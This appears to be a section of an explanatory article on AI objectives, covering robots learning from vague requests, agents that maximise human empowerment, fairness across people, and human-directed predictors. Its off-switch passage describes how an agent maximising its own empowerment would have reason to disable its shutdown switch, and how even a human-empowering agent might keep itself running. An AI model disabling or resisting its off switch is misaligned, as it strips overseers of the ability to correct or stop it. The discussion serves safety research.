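The researchers tested the language models on 45 vague requests covering three tasks: arranging apples, sorting cylinders and stacking cylinders. Conversation with the user brought the models' descriptions much closer to the intended task. Adding a picture of the desired result reduced the average number of rounds of conversation from 4.5 to 3. But 6 of 15 sets of drives for stacking were invalid, usually because the description was still ambiguous. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that repeating the process with an ambiguous description often produced different drives, which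 could prompt the robot to ask another question.

They also gave a robot the purpose of putting a red cylinder in a box and pressing a button if the cylinder was out of reach. The robot learned to do this in three or four steps, close to the minimum, and more directly than a robot guided only by novelty. This is promising for turning requests into behaviour but less informative about open-ended learning, because a robot motivated only to finish a request has no reason to explore afterwards. The purpose also didn't include anything the robot had to avoid, such as looking in somebody's bag.

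### Increasing people's control

An agent could also maximise people's empowerment instead of its own. If $A_H$ is a person's action and $S'$ is what happens next, its reward would be

$$I(A_H;S'\mid s),$$

the number of bits that the person's choice conveys to the outcome. A working off switch adds to this. If an operator is equally likely to choose "on" or "off" and the machine obeys, the choice conveys 1 bit. If the machine disables the switch, the choice conveys none. An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to disable the switch, whereas this agent has at least one reason to leave it alone. That reason might not be enough if the agent expected people to have far more options in future with it running.

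Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. Calculating a programmer's empowerment directly would be very difficult, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. For each unfinished program, they took the longest continuation that satisfies

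$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{program so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is a language model's estimate of its probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. Suppose the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fourth has a probability of 0.2. The first three together contain about 0.6 bits of surprise, and adding the fourth raises this to about 2.9. With a threshold of 1 bit, the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

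In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent less of the code they had accepted. In a separate test with a simulated programmer, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded more than twice as often as the best alternative.

This is the best evidence that the objective can improve a useful language-model assistant. But Ellis and colleagues used predictability as a substitute for empowerment, and the two don't always match. A variable's name may be hard to predict but unimportant, while a predictable default setting could expose private data. The assistant also learned from a fixed collection of programs, so the study doesn't show how an agent with this objective would behave if it kept learning and could act in the world.

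Another difficulty is deciding whose empowerment counts. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for one manager, leaving everyone else with fewer choices. Maximising total empowerment wouldn't necessarily be fair. If an assistant could give Ann 8 bits of empowerment and Ben none, or give each of them 3 bits, the first option would have the higher total.

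*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore proposes combining people's power fairly across a population and over time. With enough extra weight on the person with less power, 3 bits each would score highest. But fairness doesn't distinguish good uses of power from bad ones, so giving everyone more control could also give them more ways to hurt each other.

### Leaving the questions to people

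People could also supply the curiosity themselves, choosing the questions and using a predictor to answer them. For example, a chemist might ask how likely a new compound is to be poisonous, then decide whether to make it. The predictor would not need a drive to explore or the power to run experiments. Its developers could add experimental results to its training data and test each new version before releasing it.

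But making every action wait for a person would be slow. Claude, for example, ran thousands of commands in its August project on the Riemann hypothesis. The predictor might also never learn about a subject that nobody thought to ask about.

People could ask the predictor which experiment to do next, but if they always followed its advice, it would in effect be choosing the questions. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by adding a program that uses its forecasts to choose actions. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a similar agent, which would plan with a world model like the "scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues envisioned, and would try to increase people's long-term power.
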